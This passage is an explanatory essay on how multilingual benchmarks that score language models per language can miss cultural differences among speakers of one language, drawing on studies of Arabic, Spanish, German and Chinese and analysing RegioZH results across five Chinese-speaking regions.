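# Why benchmarks that treat language as a proxy for culture can misjudge model understanding within a single language

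## What does it mean to use language as a stand-in for culture?

A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that answers text with text. To test how well a model works outside English, researchers ask it questions in many languages and publish one score for each language, such as Spanish, Arabic or Chinese. Anyone who treats the Spanish score as a measure of how well the model understands Spanish speakers is using language as a proxy for culture. A proxy is something easy to record, here the language of a question, that stands in for something hard to measure.

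Suppose someone asks a model in Spanish at what age people can vote, without naming a country. The answer is eighteen in Mexico, but in Argentina people may vote from sixteen. A model could understand every word of the question and still be unable to determine which answer the person needs. Spanish, Arabic, English and Chinese are pluricentric languages, meaning each has more than one national or regional standard. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) point out in *INCLUDE-2.0* that in pluricentric languages, the language of a question cannot by itself settle matters like voting ages, speed limits or prescription rules.

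The same problem arises in medicine, where more is at stake. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, imagine a health question in Spanish that could come from a patient in Buenos Aires, a doctor in Madrid or a community health worker in rural Oaxaca. The three share most of a language but differ in their beliefs about illness, the clinical norms around them and the care they can get.

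### From a score to a claim about people

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which lists the answers its makers count as correct. A model's score is usually the share of its answers that match the key. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024) observed in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* that researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) still lack a shared understanding of the word "culture". Here, it means the everyday knowledge, norms, institutions and word meanings that a group of people share.

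Fluency, the command of a language's grammar and general vocabulary, is different from cultural knowledge. A model can write faultless Spanish and still say that the Chilean school year starts in September instead of March, or mistake a Mexican *torta*, which is a sandwich, for a cake, which is what the word means in Argentina. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) makes a finer distinction, separating linguistic form and style (how people put things), common ground (the knowledge people assume that others share), aboutness (the topics people care to talk about) and objectives or values. Fluency is a matter of form, but even form involves more than grammar. For example, a Polish speaker can politely phrase an offer of help as a command, which would sound rude in English. Questions with one right answer, which benchmarks mainly use, mostly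 test common ground.

The inference from a language score to cultural understanding then runs like this, with L standing for any language:

1. The questions in the benchmark are in L.
2. The model's answers match the answer key on a large share of them.
3. So the model can read L and knows the things that the key covers.
4. The things that the key covers are the things that speakers of L know and do.
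5. So the model understands the speakers of L.

The claim about reading and knowledge follows fairly safely from the score, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The fourth step is the weak point, because the score gives no evidence that one answer key can represent everyone who speaks the language. Assuming that it can does little harm if all the speakers live under the same laws and share the same habits. But if they differ, there is no single set of things that speakers of L know and do, and a high score shows at most that the model understands the speakers whose answers are in the key.

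Suppose a Spanish benchmark has 100 questions, none of which names a country, and 30 of them have different correct answers in Mexico and Argentina. If a model gets all 100 right by a Mexican key, the same answers get only 70 right by an Argentine key. More generally, if two keys disagree on a share *d* of the questions, a model that scores *s* by one key may score as little as *s* − *d* by the other. The difference between the two scores is a within-language gap, which a single published score of 100 for Spanish does not show. Such gaps also occur in practice, and *RegioZH* (2026), a test of Chinese expressions from five regions, reports some large ones.

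A low score is also hard to interpret. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared a model's answers to survey questions with those of people in different countries. In preliminary tests, Meta's Llama 3 came closer to Chinese respondents when the researchers asked in English than when they asked in Chinese. They attributed this to the model's weaker Chinese. A reader who took the Chinese-language result as a measure of cultural understanding would have underrated the model. Partly for this reason, Xu and colleagues sorted cultures by region and asked all their questions in English.

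### Four types of question

How wrong the inference is depends on what the questions are about. Romanou and colleagues collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school, university, professional and licensing exams, and sorted them by how the answer relates to a place.

Region-agnostic questions, such as those about arithmetic or the laws of physics, have the same answer everywhere, which makes them a useful control. If a model solves an equation in English but fails on the same equation in Spanish, the cause is probably trouble with the language rather than missing local knowledge.

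Romanou and colleagues call a question region-conditional when its answer depends on the place. Examples include questions about the voting age, a speed limit, the licence a nurse needs, or disputed events that national curricula present differently. They use the label even when the question names its country. A question about Peruvian civil procedure is still region-conditional, because the same question about Chile could have a different answer. Naming the country removes the ambiguity, but the model still has to know Peru's rule and not confuse it with Chile's.

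A region-anchored question is about a fact tied to one place but widely documented elsewhere, such as the capital of Peru, which a model can learn from an English encyclopedia. A region-embedded question is about a fact tied to one place and recorded mainly in local sources, such as the name of a village dance or a cooking technique used in one province. A model usually needs material in the local language to answer it, and the models that Romanou and colleagues tested did worse on such questions than on region-anchored ones.

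Classifying a fact as anchored or embedded takes judgement. The rule of thumb is whether major English-language reference works reliably cover the fact, which the researchers admit makes the embedded category partly a matter of definition. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels. To check them, two human experts independently labelled a sample of 100 questions. They agreed with each other on 76% of the questions and with GPT-5.5 on about 80% on average. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing large groups of questions, but any single label could well be wrong.

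The types of question also undermine the inference in different ways. Region-agnostic questions have the same answer for all speakers, so a model can answer them all without knowing anything about any speaker's culture. The answers to region-conditional questions vary by region, so a single answer key is wrong for some speakers. Facts tied to one place are the same for every speaker (the capital of Peru is always Lima), but a benchmark may cover some places much more than others. A model that knows almost nothing about Bolivia could score very well on a Spanish benchmark full of facts about Spain.

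### Three kinds of test

Multilingual benchmarks differ in where their questions come from and in what their makers record about those questions. Both affect what we can conclude from a score.

Many multilingual benchmarks are translations. MMLU is a large English multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects, which MMMLU translates into 14 languages and Global-MMLU into 42. Translation keeps the content fixed while the language changes, so a researcher can learn something about a model's Spanish (or about the translation) from a drop in its score between English and Spanish. But the content is American, and Romanou and colleagues class both benchmarks as US-centric and credit each with a single country. A question on American law still tests American law when it is translated into Spanish. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026),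 a synthesis of more than 50 papers, reports that Global-MMLU's own creators showed that translated questions can keep the cultural assumptions of the English originals, and that model rankings may change when only the culturally sensitive questions count.

Translating a benchmark carries over its answer key along with the questions, and the original is not always in English. Bui and colleagues describe two medical benchmarks, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, whose makers translated a Spanish licensing exam into several languages and kept the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in all of them, without consulting doctors elsewhere. Bui and colleagues also describe how researchers scored a chatbot that gives Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. The scoring rubrics came from a benchmark called HealthBench and reflected Western practice. The chatbot lost marks for dietary advice suited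 to India because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice because it left out US federal law.

Experts disagree about whether a benchmark should use the same answer key in every language. Bui and colleagues asked 170 medical professionals, 121 NLP researchers and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. The anthropologists favoured adapting, while the other two professions were divided. Much of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of medical question as one. How a drug works in the body is the same everywhere, so the key should still be correct after translation, but who should get a cancer screening, and when, depends on national guidelines, so the key may not be.

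Other benchmarks use questions that people originally wrote in the language. EXAMS draws on high-school exams in 16 languages, and MultiLoKo, which covers 31 languages, has native questions as well as translated ones. Native questions avoid the American content, and a high score on them shows that a model can handle material that some speakers of the language wrote for their own purposes, but not which speakers. Romanou and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks gives the number of languages for EXAMS and MultiLoKo, but not the number of countries. If a benchmark labels its questions only as "Spanish", nobody can later separate the questions from Madrid from the questions from Lima, and the results cannot show a gap within the language, even a large one.

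A few benchmarks record a locale, which is a language paired with a place, such as Spanish in Mexico. BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge, has 13 languages and 16 such pairs, so few of its languages can appear in more than one country. CulturalBench covers 45 countries but asks every question in English, so it distinguishes between countries without testing their local languages. INCLUDE-2.0 has the most pairs, with 127 drawn from 91 languages and 86 countries. Its Spanish questions come from 20 countries and its Arabic questions from eight. But only ten of its languages appear in more than one country, and some pairs have very few questions, such as 48 for Spanish in Panama and 18 for Arabic in Kuwait.

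Locale labels let a researcher measure how a model does on material from a given country, but comparing countries takes more care. Romanou and colleagues warn that their questions are not parallel, since each country's set comes from different exams, in different subjects and at different levels. If a model scores 80% on the Chilean questions and 70% on the Peruvian ones, the Peruvian exams may just be harder. A fair comparison needs questions matched across regions or some way to correct for difficulty. Country labels also miss cultural differences among people in the same country.

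### How common the proxy has been

In 2022, before most of the benchmarks appeared, Hershcovich and colleagues warned that culture varies greatly within languages and that nobody should assume "English" represents one set of interests, norms and views of the world. The developers of one Spanish model, for example, had not separated the Spanish of Spain from that of Argentina, despite considerable differences in grammar. A model built for Algerian Arabic did better than general Arabic and multilingual models at telling whether a text was positive or negative. Hershcovich and colleagues argued that treating a language as uniform risks favouring some of its cultures over others. They also noted that fairly similar cultures can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries.

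A review from two years later shows how much researchers still relied on language. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. Each paper's choice of dataset determined what "culture" meant. Sometimes it meant food or etiquette, but very often it meant a group of people identified by where they live or what language they speak. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as the proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both.

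The survey's wording leaves it unclear whether the 17 papers that used both are also among the 37 and the 35, and its chart lists several papers under both headings. If the 17 are included, 18 papers used language without region. If they are separate, 35 did. So roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the sample relied on language with no regional label. These papers were about culture, and the researchers who wrote them had presumably thought about it more than most. The survey did not set out to cover ordinary multilingual benchmarks, and it stops in 2024, so it is better evidence of what was normal then than of what researchers do now.

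### The case for using language

There are some good reasons to use language as a proxy for culture, and the most practical is that language is always present. Bui and colleagues note that every prompt is in some language, while the rest of the context (which health system, which guidelines, which beliefs) is there only if somebody states it, and often nobody does. Language then becomes the default source of cultural information. This is a strong justification for a model that has to reply to a stranger. A question in Spanish is more likely to come from Mexico than from Norway, and a model that ignored that clue would do worse. The justification is weaker for benchmark makers, who usually know where their questions came from and could record it.

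Proxies are also unavoidable. Adilazuarda and colleagues call it sensible to study culture through things a dataset can capture, and mainly ask researchers to state which proxy they have chosen. Bagheri Nezhad similarly considers proxies useful as long as readers treat each one as a partial view of a culture. On this view, the Spanish score is fine as a measure of performance in Spanish, and the error lies in what people conclude from it.

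*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using language in particular. The researchers trained models to reflect the values of nine cultures, which they told apart by main spoken language. They agree that language is only a part of culture, but give three reasons for using it anyway. First, cultural boundaries are fluid, so one can reasonably draw them by language, region or religion. Second, other NLP researchers also draw them by language. Third, most of the available benchmarks are sorted by language, so someone testing a model can find material on Arabic but not on Morocco or Jordan.

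The reasons are not equally strong. Because boundaries are fluid, no way of dividing people up is perfect, but this doesn't establish whether language is a good way for this purpose. Other researchers do the same, but that shows only that the practice is common. The lack of data was a serious constraint in 2024, but it has eased. INCLUDE-2.0 now has 4,749 Arabic questions from Jordan and 193 from Morocco, along with 2,956 in Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak. However, these are exam questions, and Li and colleagues mostly needed tests for things like hate speech and offensive language, so the data they needed may still be lacking.

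Li and colleagues took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, migration and the roles of men and women. Where several countries shared a language, they chose representative ones and treated the average of their answers as the correct answer. Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic, and Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish. Averaging does no harm when the two countries agree, but if most people in one strongly agreed with a statement and most people in the other strongly disagreed, the average would land in the middle, where few people in either country stand. The researchers reviewed the countries' answers by hand before combining them, and wrote that where the answers diverged significantly, it would be necessary to consider training separate models in future.

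## Why do people who share a language live and think differently?

Speakers of one language can differ enough in their survey answers to make an average misleading, even though a Jordanian can read an Iraqi newspaper and a Mexican can follow an Argentine film. A language can spread to places with very different pasts, and it can remain shared after a border divides its speakers. Colonial history, government, migration and the mix of ethnic and religious groups can all lead speakers of the same language to live and think differently, and often several of these factors act at once.

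### Colonial history

Broadly defined, an Arab is anyone whose native language is Arabic, a group of more than 420 million people. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025) questions the common assumption that they all share one culture. Most of them learn the same written standard at school, but at home they speak local varieties that Arabic speakers from elsewhere may not fully understand.

Colonial rule added to these differences. France governed Algeria from 1830 to 1962 and Tunisia from 1881 to 1956, and the Arabic names of the months in both countries still come from French. August is *ut*, from *août*. In Egypt it is *aghustus*, and in Lebanon, Syria and Iraq it is *ab*, from Aramaic, which people there spoke before Arabic. A test could ask when a Tunisian office reopens if the notice on its door says 1 *ut*, and a good reader of Arabic in Baghdad might not know. Colonial rule alone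 doesn't explain the difference, because France also governed Lebanon and Syria, though only for about a quarter of a century, and the older names survived there.

After independence, each state chose its own weekend. Morocco and Tunisia rest on Saturday and Sunday, as France does. Algeria moved its weekend to Thursday and Friday in 1976, then to Friday and Saturday in 2009. The answer to "Are the banks open on Friday?" therefore differs between Algiers and Tunis, although both cities were once under French rule.

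Spanish has a similar history of contact with other languages. Mexicans call an avocado *aguacate*, from Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, while Peruvians, Chileans and Argentines call it *palta*, from Quechua, the language of the Incas.

Arabic speakers also disagree about how much they have in common. Keleg describes two extreme views. One is Arab nationalism, which gained ground in the twentieth century and aimed to unite the Arab countries. The other puts the individual nation first and traces it to a pre-Islamic civilisation, such as ancient Egypt or Babylon. The Wikipedia articles on "Arab" in Standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic lean towards the first view, whereas the Egyptian Arabic article links Arabs with the Gulf and the Levant and leaves out Egypt.

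Differences between varieties of a language affect how people interpret each other's writing. Keleg cites research on annotators, the people who label texts so that programs can learn from them. Arabic-speaking annotators judged possible hate speech more harshly when it was in a dialect they didn't speak, and they were worse at spotting sarcasm. Across 15 datasets, annotators agreed less as the texts became more dialectal. Unfamiliar words may explain much of this, but Keleg thinks gaps in cultural knowledge are another plausible cause. In one dataset, annotators labeled two sarcastically used lines from Egyptian films as hate speech, perhaps because they had never seen the films.

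### Government

Germany shows how separate governments can affect people who start with the same language. In 1945 the Allies divided the country according to where their armies stood and what they could agree on, not according to how Germans thought. East Germany became a communist state that controlled the schools and the press, and the two halves reunited only in 1990.

By then everyday life in East and West Germany had come to differ, and so had some of the words for it. East Germans called a roast chicken a *Broiler*, while West Germans called it a *Hähnchen*. At about fourteen, many East Germans went through the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony that the state promoted, while many West Germans had a church confirmation. The *Jugendweihe* is still popular in the East, so a question about how German families mark that age has different typical answers in Leipzig and in Munich.

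Attitudes diverged too. In 1988, an East German with a university degree took home 15% more than a manual worker, while in West Germany the difference was 70%. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, asked how living under the East German system had affected people's views of the state. Decades of intrusive government might have turned East Germans against it or convinced them it was necessary.

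Economists used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for people's financial security in unemployment, illness and old age, when they need care, and when they have a family to support. Their options ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". The economists had about 7,000 responses from people who had lived in the East before reunification and 11,400 from the West German sample, and they allowed for differences in age, income, education and work.

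In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to want the state to take all or most of the responsibility, depending on the situation. They were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap to close almost completely in 20 to 40 years, but it has closed more slowly. When the panel survey repeated the questions in 2017, 48% of people from the East and 35% of people from the West wanted the state to take the main responsibility for families, while 74% and 69% wanted it to do so for the unemployed. Most of the narrowing since 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, and few individuals changed their minds. Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent leaned further towards the state on two of the five questions.

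These are differences between averages, and the groups overlap considerably. A test built on the assumption that every East German favours state support for families would be wrong for half of them.

The main objection is that communism may not have caused the differences between East and West Germans. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that the division was a poor natural experiment. The two regions already differed socially and economically before the war, and the war and the occupying armies affected them differently. About a fifth of the East's population then fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were not typical of the rest. If people who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, the East's population would have become more supportive of it on average without communism changing anyone's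 views.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated some of this. They pointed out that average incomes in the two areas were almost identical between the wars, and that voting in 1898 suggests the West was, if anything, more in favour of state intervention. If the gap came only from who had left, they argued, each person's views should have stayed the same after 1990. Instead, East Germans moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002. The gap was also widest among older people, who had spent longer under communism.

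This is a reasonable answer to the argument about emigration. It does less to rule out the effects of the war and the Soviet occupation, since older people had lived through those too. But the dispute is about why the two populations differ, and the difference affects a test of German whatever its cause.

### Migration

From the mid-nineteenth century to the 1930s, millions of people left southern China for South-East Asia. Most of those who settled in British Malaya, now Malaysia and Singapore, spoke Hokkien, Teochew, Cantonese or Hakka, which a Mandarin speaker cannot follow. Their new neighbours spoke Malay, and the colonial government used English. Later generations learned Mandarin at school but kept many local words. Most people in Beijing would make little sense of *basha* (market, from the Malay *pasar*) or *luoli* (truck, from the English "lorry").

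Some familiar words also took on new meanings. Tins of Milo, a chocolate malt drink, used to carry a picture of a footballer, and coffee-shop customers began to order it in Hokkien as *tak kiu*, "kick ball", written 踢球, which ordinarily means playing football. *RegioZH* includes a question in which someone fondly remembers having a cup of 踢球 as a child, and the task is to pick out the replies that misunderstand. A friend who says they love iced Milo has understood, but one who says how naughty it was to play football in a coffee shop has taken the phrase literally. The characters are all elementary, so knowing more standard Chinese vocabulary wouldn't help.

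Migrants from the same place can also grow different from each other. Chinese Singaporeans and Chinese Malaysians have largely the same origins, but Singapore's schools now teach most subjects in English, while Malaysia still funds primary schools that teach in Mandarin.

### Ethnic and religious diversity

People who share a country as well as a language may still keep different calendars. Most Egyptian Christians are Copts, whose church celebrates Christmas on 7 January, a public holiday in Egypt. Lebanon's Christmas holiday is on 25 December. So a question in Arabic about the date of Christmas has at least two good answers, and many Arabic speakers don't celebrate it. In North Africa, the Amazigh, whose ancestors lived there before the Arabs arrived, have their own new year, which is a public holiday on 12 January in Algeria and 14 January in Morocco.

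A test can easily leave out some speakers of a language by accident. Keleg criticises a set of more than 8,000 true-or-false statements that a language model generated about Arab culture. The answer key marks as true the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity, although Egypt and Lebanon have large Christian minorities and Morocco still has a Jewish one. Keleg suggests that "most Arabs" would be more accurate. The key also marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés, although they do in many Arab countries.

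Religion can link people across borders as well as divide them within one. White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan (2021), in *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries*, measured both effects with the cultural fixation index. This is an adaptation of a formula that geneticists use to compare populations, with survey answers in place of gene variants. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question, the formula is

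F = σ² / (p(1 − p)),

where *p* is the average share of people who answer yes, and σ is the distance of each group from that average. If the groups answer identically, F is 0. If everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no, it is 1. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of the other say yes. Then *p* is 0.6, σ is 0.1, and F is about 0.04.

White and colleagues applied the index to World Values Survey responses from 243,118 people in 88 countries, collected between 2005 and 2019, according to LSE's summary of the research, *religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*. People who shared a religion were more alike culturally than people who didn't, both within and across countries. The cultural distance from non-religious people was small for Christians, Jews and Buddhists on many dimensions, but large for Hindus and for the Druze, most of whom speak Arabic.

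Religion goes along with factors such as region, wealth and political history, and a survey cannot assign people a faith at random, so differences between religious groups may not be due to religion itself. The comparisons within countries partly address this problem, because people in one country live under the same government and often speak the same language, but religious groups in a country may still differ in income or in where they live.

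*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites an earlier analysis of the same survey, in which the United States and China each differed from other countries by 0.10 to 0.20 on the index. Distances between groups within a country reached 0.12. For a single yes-or-no question, that is the distance between a group in which 67% answer yes and one in which 33% do. The most distant groups inside one country can therefore be further apart than some pairs of countries, which is a problem for tests that use country instead of language as a proxy for culture.

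### When the causes overlap

It is often impossible to trace a difference to a single cause. In written Chinese, for example, the choice of script partly reflects government decisions. The government of Mainland China began simplifying many characters in the 1950s. Taiwan, where the rival Nationalist government had moved in 1949, kept the traditional characters, as did Hong Kong under British rule. Singapore and Chinese schools in Malaysia later adopted the simplified ones.

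Script is easier to record than culture, but it doesn't fix the problem with using language as a proxy, because converting simplified to traditional characters doesn't turn Mainland Chinese into the Chinese used in Taiwan. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. "Milk tea" is often written with the same characters in both places, and "brand" is the same word in two scripts. But a computer mouse is a *shubiao* on the Mainland and a *huashu* in Taiwan, which are different words in either script. The mouse reached ordinary offices decades after 1949, when the two sides had had little contact for a generation. Lyu and colleagues took 110 terms that differ between the two places from earlier research on their vocabularies.

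Places that share a script can also have different histories. Hong Kong and Taiwan both use traditional characters, but Britain governed Hong Kong until 1997, while Japan governed Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, and most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese. One *RegioZH* question about a medical appointment in Hong Kong contains no special terms, but to answer it, a reader has to know how public and private healthcare differ there and how long people expect to wait. Singapore and the Mainland both use simplified characters, but a reader who knows them may not know that 踢球 (literally "kick ball") can be a drink in Singapore.

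### Farming and ways of thinking in China

People in Mainland China share a government, a script and an official language, but they don't all think alike either. In 2014 the psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues argued that people born in the rice-growing south think more communally than people born in the wheat-growing north. Talhelm explained in Scientific American's *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?* that wheat farmers need their neighbours less than rice farmers do, because rice farmers exchange labour and have to agree on when to flood their fields and how to keep shared canals clear.

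North and south China differ in more than their crops. Climate, history or the varieties of Chinese that people speak at home could also explain the result. Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tried to rule out such explanations by comparing two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in northern China. The government set up both farms in the 1950s on land that hardly anyone had farmed. One grew rice, while the other grew wheat because most of its land was too far above the Yellow River to irrigate cheaply. Officials assigned people to the farms with little regard for their background or preferences. Only one of the 234 farmers in the study was born in a province that mainly grew rice, so southern dialects or family traditions are unlikely to explain any difference between the farms.

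The farmers did three tasks:

- They drew circles for themselves and their relatives, and the researchers measured how much larger they drew themselves.
- They imagined doing business with a friend or a stranger who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish that person.
- They chose which two of three pictures belonged together, such as a rabbit with a carrot (which it eats) or with a cat (another animal).

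Rice farmers drew themselves smaller, favoured friends over strangers more strongly, and more often paired things by their relationship, such as the rabbit with the carrot. The correlations with farm type were small, at 0.18, 0.18 and 0.15 respectively. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation between individuals. But rice farmers' extra favouritism towards friends, worth about $24 in the task, was roughly half the difference between Americans and Singaporeans in an earlier study.

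The differences persisted among farmers on the rice farm who hadn't grown rice that year. Talhelm and Dong take this to mean that the habits belong to the community and don't depend on each person's recent work.

The study has weaknesses, some of which Talhelm and Dong acknowledge. They couldn't draw a random sample and didn't register their plans in advance. When farmers drew friends instead of relatives, the two farms showed no clear difference. The result on the picture task appears only after adjusting for factors such as age and the mother's education. With only one farm of each type, some other difference between the two communities could explain the results. Talhelm and Dong reply that the farms have nearly the same weather, answered to the same state body and introduced major policies at about the same time, and that the differences are in the same direction as those between the wider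 north and south. Farming probably has some effect, but comparing two farms can't establish how large it is.

The studies of Germany and China measured attitudes and habits of thought, so they are most relevant to tests that ask what people value or how they would behave, such as whether they would forgive a friend who cheated in a deal. They also weaken the assumption that people who share a language and citizenship would give the same answer.

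### How far a shared language predicts shared culture

Even so, people who share a language usually have more in common than people who don't. Children learn manners, stories and beliefs largely from the people who teach them to speak. Linguists reconstruct language family trees by comparing related words, and *Shared Cultural History as a Predictor of Political and Economic Changes* cites several lines of research in which these trees strongly predict many cultural traits. This may be partly because groups inherit customs along with their language. Customs may also spread faster between people who can roughly understand each other, as Spanish and Portuguese speakers can.

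Survey data suggest the same thing. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* compares how secular and how cosmopolitan people are in 109 nations, and finds that the differences are related to the nations' linguistic and cultural history. Western Europe and its former colonies in Australasia and the Americas score highest on these measures. *Cultural variations in sentiments* compares the feelings people associate with words in 17 cultures, and finds that Mexico City and Costa Rica are similar. They share Spanish but are also in the same part of the world, so geography may explain the similarity as much as language does.

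Spolaore and Wacziarg (2015), in *Ancestry, Language and Culture*, show more directly how loosely language and culture are connected. They used 98 questions from the World Values Survey to measure differences in values between 74 countries, or 2,701 pairs. They also measured how far apart the countries were in religion and in language, for example by counting how many branches of a family tree two languages share. The three distances tended to rise together, but the correlations were not large.

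They mainly studied ancestry, which they measured by genetic distance, a rough guide to how long ago two populations separated. Genetic distance had a correlation of 0.22 with distance in language and 0.27 with distance in values, so ancestry accounts for about 7% of the variation in values between pairs of countries. The link with values was strongest for questions about politics and society, at 0.30, and weak for questions about work, at 0.07. They found no significant positive link for questions about the family.

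Conquest and migration help to explain why language, ancestry and culture do not always match. Hungarians speak a language that Magyar conquerors brought, but genetically they are very close to Poles. The descendants of enslaved Africans in the Americas mostly speak European languages. When Spolaore and Wacziarg left out the Americas and Oceania, the link between ancestry and language became nearly twice as strong. Sharing English or Spanish may therefore be an especially poor guide to shared ancestry or culture, because conquest and settlement brought these languages to most of the countries where people now speak them.

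Most of the 2,701 pairs are of countries with different languages, such as Japan and Brazil. The correlations are therefore better evidence about whether people with distant languages hold different values than about how alike two Spanish-speaking countries are.

How closely language and culture are linked also depends on what a test covers. Songs, jokes and television series can spread wherever people understand them, so a Mexican and an Argentine may know many of the same ones. But voting ages and school calendars differ from country to country, even when people speak the same language.

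## How well do models understand Chinese from five regions?

*RegioZH*, released in November 2026, tests how well language models understand local expressions from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. It has 2,607 multiple-choice questions, with 515 to 536 for each region. The 11 models tested answered, on average, almost twice as many questions correctly for Taiwan as for Singapore.

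### How the questions work

Three native speakers from each region wrote its questions. They had to check every expression against a dictionary, a news article or another reliable source, and drop it if the sources conflicted. Fifteen people can't represent all the speakers in five regions, and the researchers admit that the questions may lean towards urban usage or that of one generation.

Three specialists in Chinese linguistics then reviewed 2,750 draft questions and voted to keep, revise or remove each one. To measure how far the votes agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

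κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The observed agreement, P, is 0.881, and the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.5, so κ is 0.762. This is fairly high, since 1 would mean perfect agreement. But the specialists were voting on whether a question was fit to use, so we can't tell from their agreement whether three Singaporeans, working alone, would choose the same answers to a Singaporean question.

A typical question gives a remark that contains a local expression, then several replies to it. The model has to pick the replies that understood the remark or, in other questions, the ones that misunderstood it. One question depends on the word 做工 (*zuogong*), which usually means going to work in Singapore and Malaysia, but on the Mainland usually means the workmanship of an object. Someone remarks that 做工 doesn't pay much but brings in enough to live on, and the model has to find the replies that misunderstand:

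- The first sympathises with the speaker for spending holidays on a part-time job.
- The second is about earning more from handicrafts.
- The third advises doing less physical labour and spending the time on self-improvement.
- The fourth praises the workmanship of a garment and says it should earn more.

The second and fourth replies take the word in its Mainland sense, so the correct answer is both of them. GLM-4, a Chinese model, correctly explained that the speaker was talking about paid work, but it picked only the fourth reply. It got no credit because a model has to choose exactly the right set of options. The question about drinking a cup of 踢球, or Milo, works the same way.

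Nearly all the questions have four options. A model can choose one or more of them, which makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 6.7%.

### What the models scored

The researchers also report how well people did on the same questions. The last column below gives the difference in percentage points.

| Region | Average of 11 models | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
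| Taiwan | 60.9% | 83.4% | 22.5 |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 85.6% | 27.5 |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 78.1% | 23.9 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 81.5% | 42.1 |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 79.5% | 48.0 |

All 11 models did worse on Singapore than on Taiwan. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the best Singapore score, at 57.7%, but that was 20 points below its Taiwan score. SEA-LION and SeaLLMs, which are meant for South-East Asian languages, got only 36.9% and 30.3% on Singapore. None of the 11 is among the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the results are better evidence of how the regions compare than of what the best current model can do.

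Models score 29.4 points lower on the Singaporean questions than on the Taiwanese ones. Part of this gap could arise because the Singaporean questions are harder or less clear. If so, people should also score lower on them, and they did, but only by 3.9 points. Models trail people by 48.0 points for Singapore and 22.5 for Taiwan, so a gap of 25.5 points remains after adjusting for human scores.

This adjustment depends on human scores, but *RegioZH* doesn't describe the people who took the test. It is unclear how many there were or whether they answered only the questions from their own region. The margins of error are about what a single set of answers per region would give.

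Subtracting human scores also assumes that whatever makes a question hard for people makes it equally hard for models. This is reasonable for badly worded questions, which would confuse both, but less so for questions about slang that Singaporeans hear from childhood and rarely write down. Those questions would be easy for locals and very hard for a model that learns from text, and subtracting human scores would not remove any of that difference. So the 25.5 points probably don't come from ambiguous questions, but they may partly reflect how far each region's writers chose to depart from standard Chinese.

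### Guessing, marking and mismatched questions

Some of the scores are suspiciously low. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, got 7.1% on the Mainland questions and 6.3% on the Hong Kong ones, which is what random guessing would give. A program that ignored the questions and always gave each region's most common answer would get 20.5% overall, and eight of the 55 scores for individual models and regions are below that. A model that scores this low is probably having trouble with the format, for example by always choosing only one option when two are correct.

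SEA-LION had the oddest results, scoring 74.2% on Taiwan but only 8.5% on Hong Kong. Its Taiwan score shows that it could handle the format. On Hong Kong, it may have failed to understand the questions or answered them in a way that the marking program couldn't read. The researchers don't report how many answers were unreadable. They checked whether the order of the options or the wording of the instructions affected the results, but not for SEA-LION, SeaLLMs, Gemma or Baichuan, which account for seven of the eight very low scores.

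Five models scored below 20.5% in at least one region. Without them, the other six average 74% on Taiwan and 40% on Singapore, and the gap grows to 34 points, so very low scores don't explain Singapore's position. Hong Kong's gap with the Mainland shrinks from 19 points to 12, so very low scores explain part of its position.

The strict marking matters more for Singapore. Regions differ in how many of their questions have one, two or three correct options, and a model that tends to choose too few loses more marks where two or three are correct. To correct for this, the researchers worked out each model's accuracy separately for the three kinds of question, then combined the results in the same proportions for every region:

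A = 0.351 A₁ + 0.563 A₂ + 0.087 A₃

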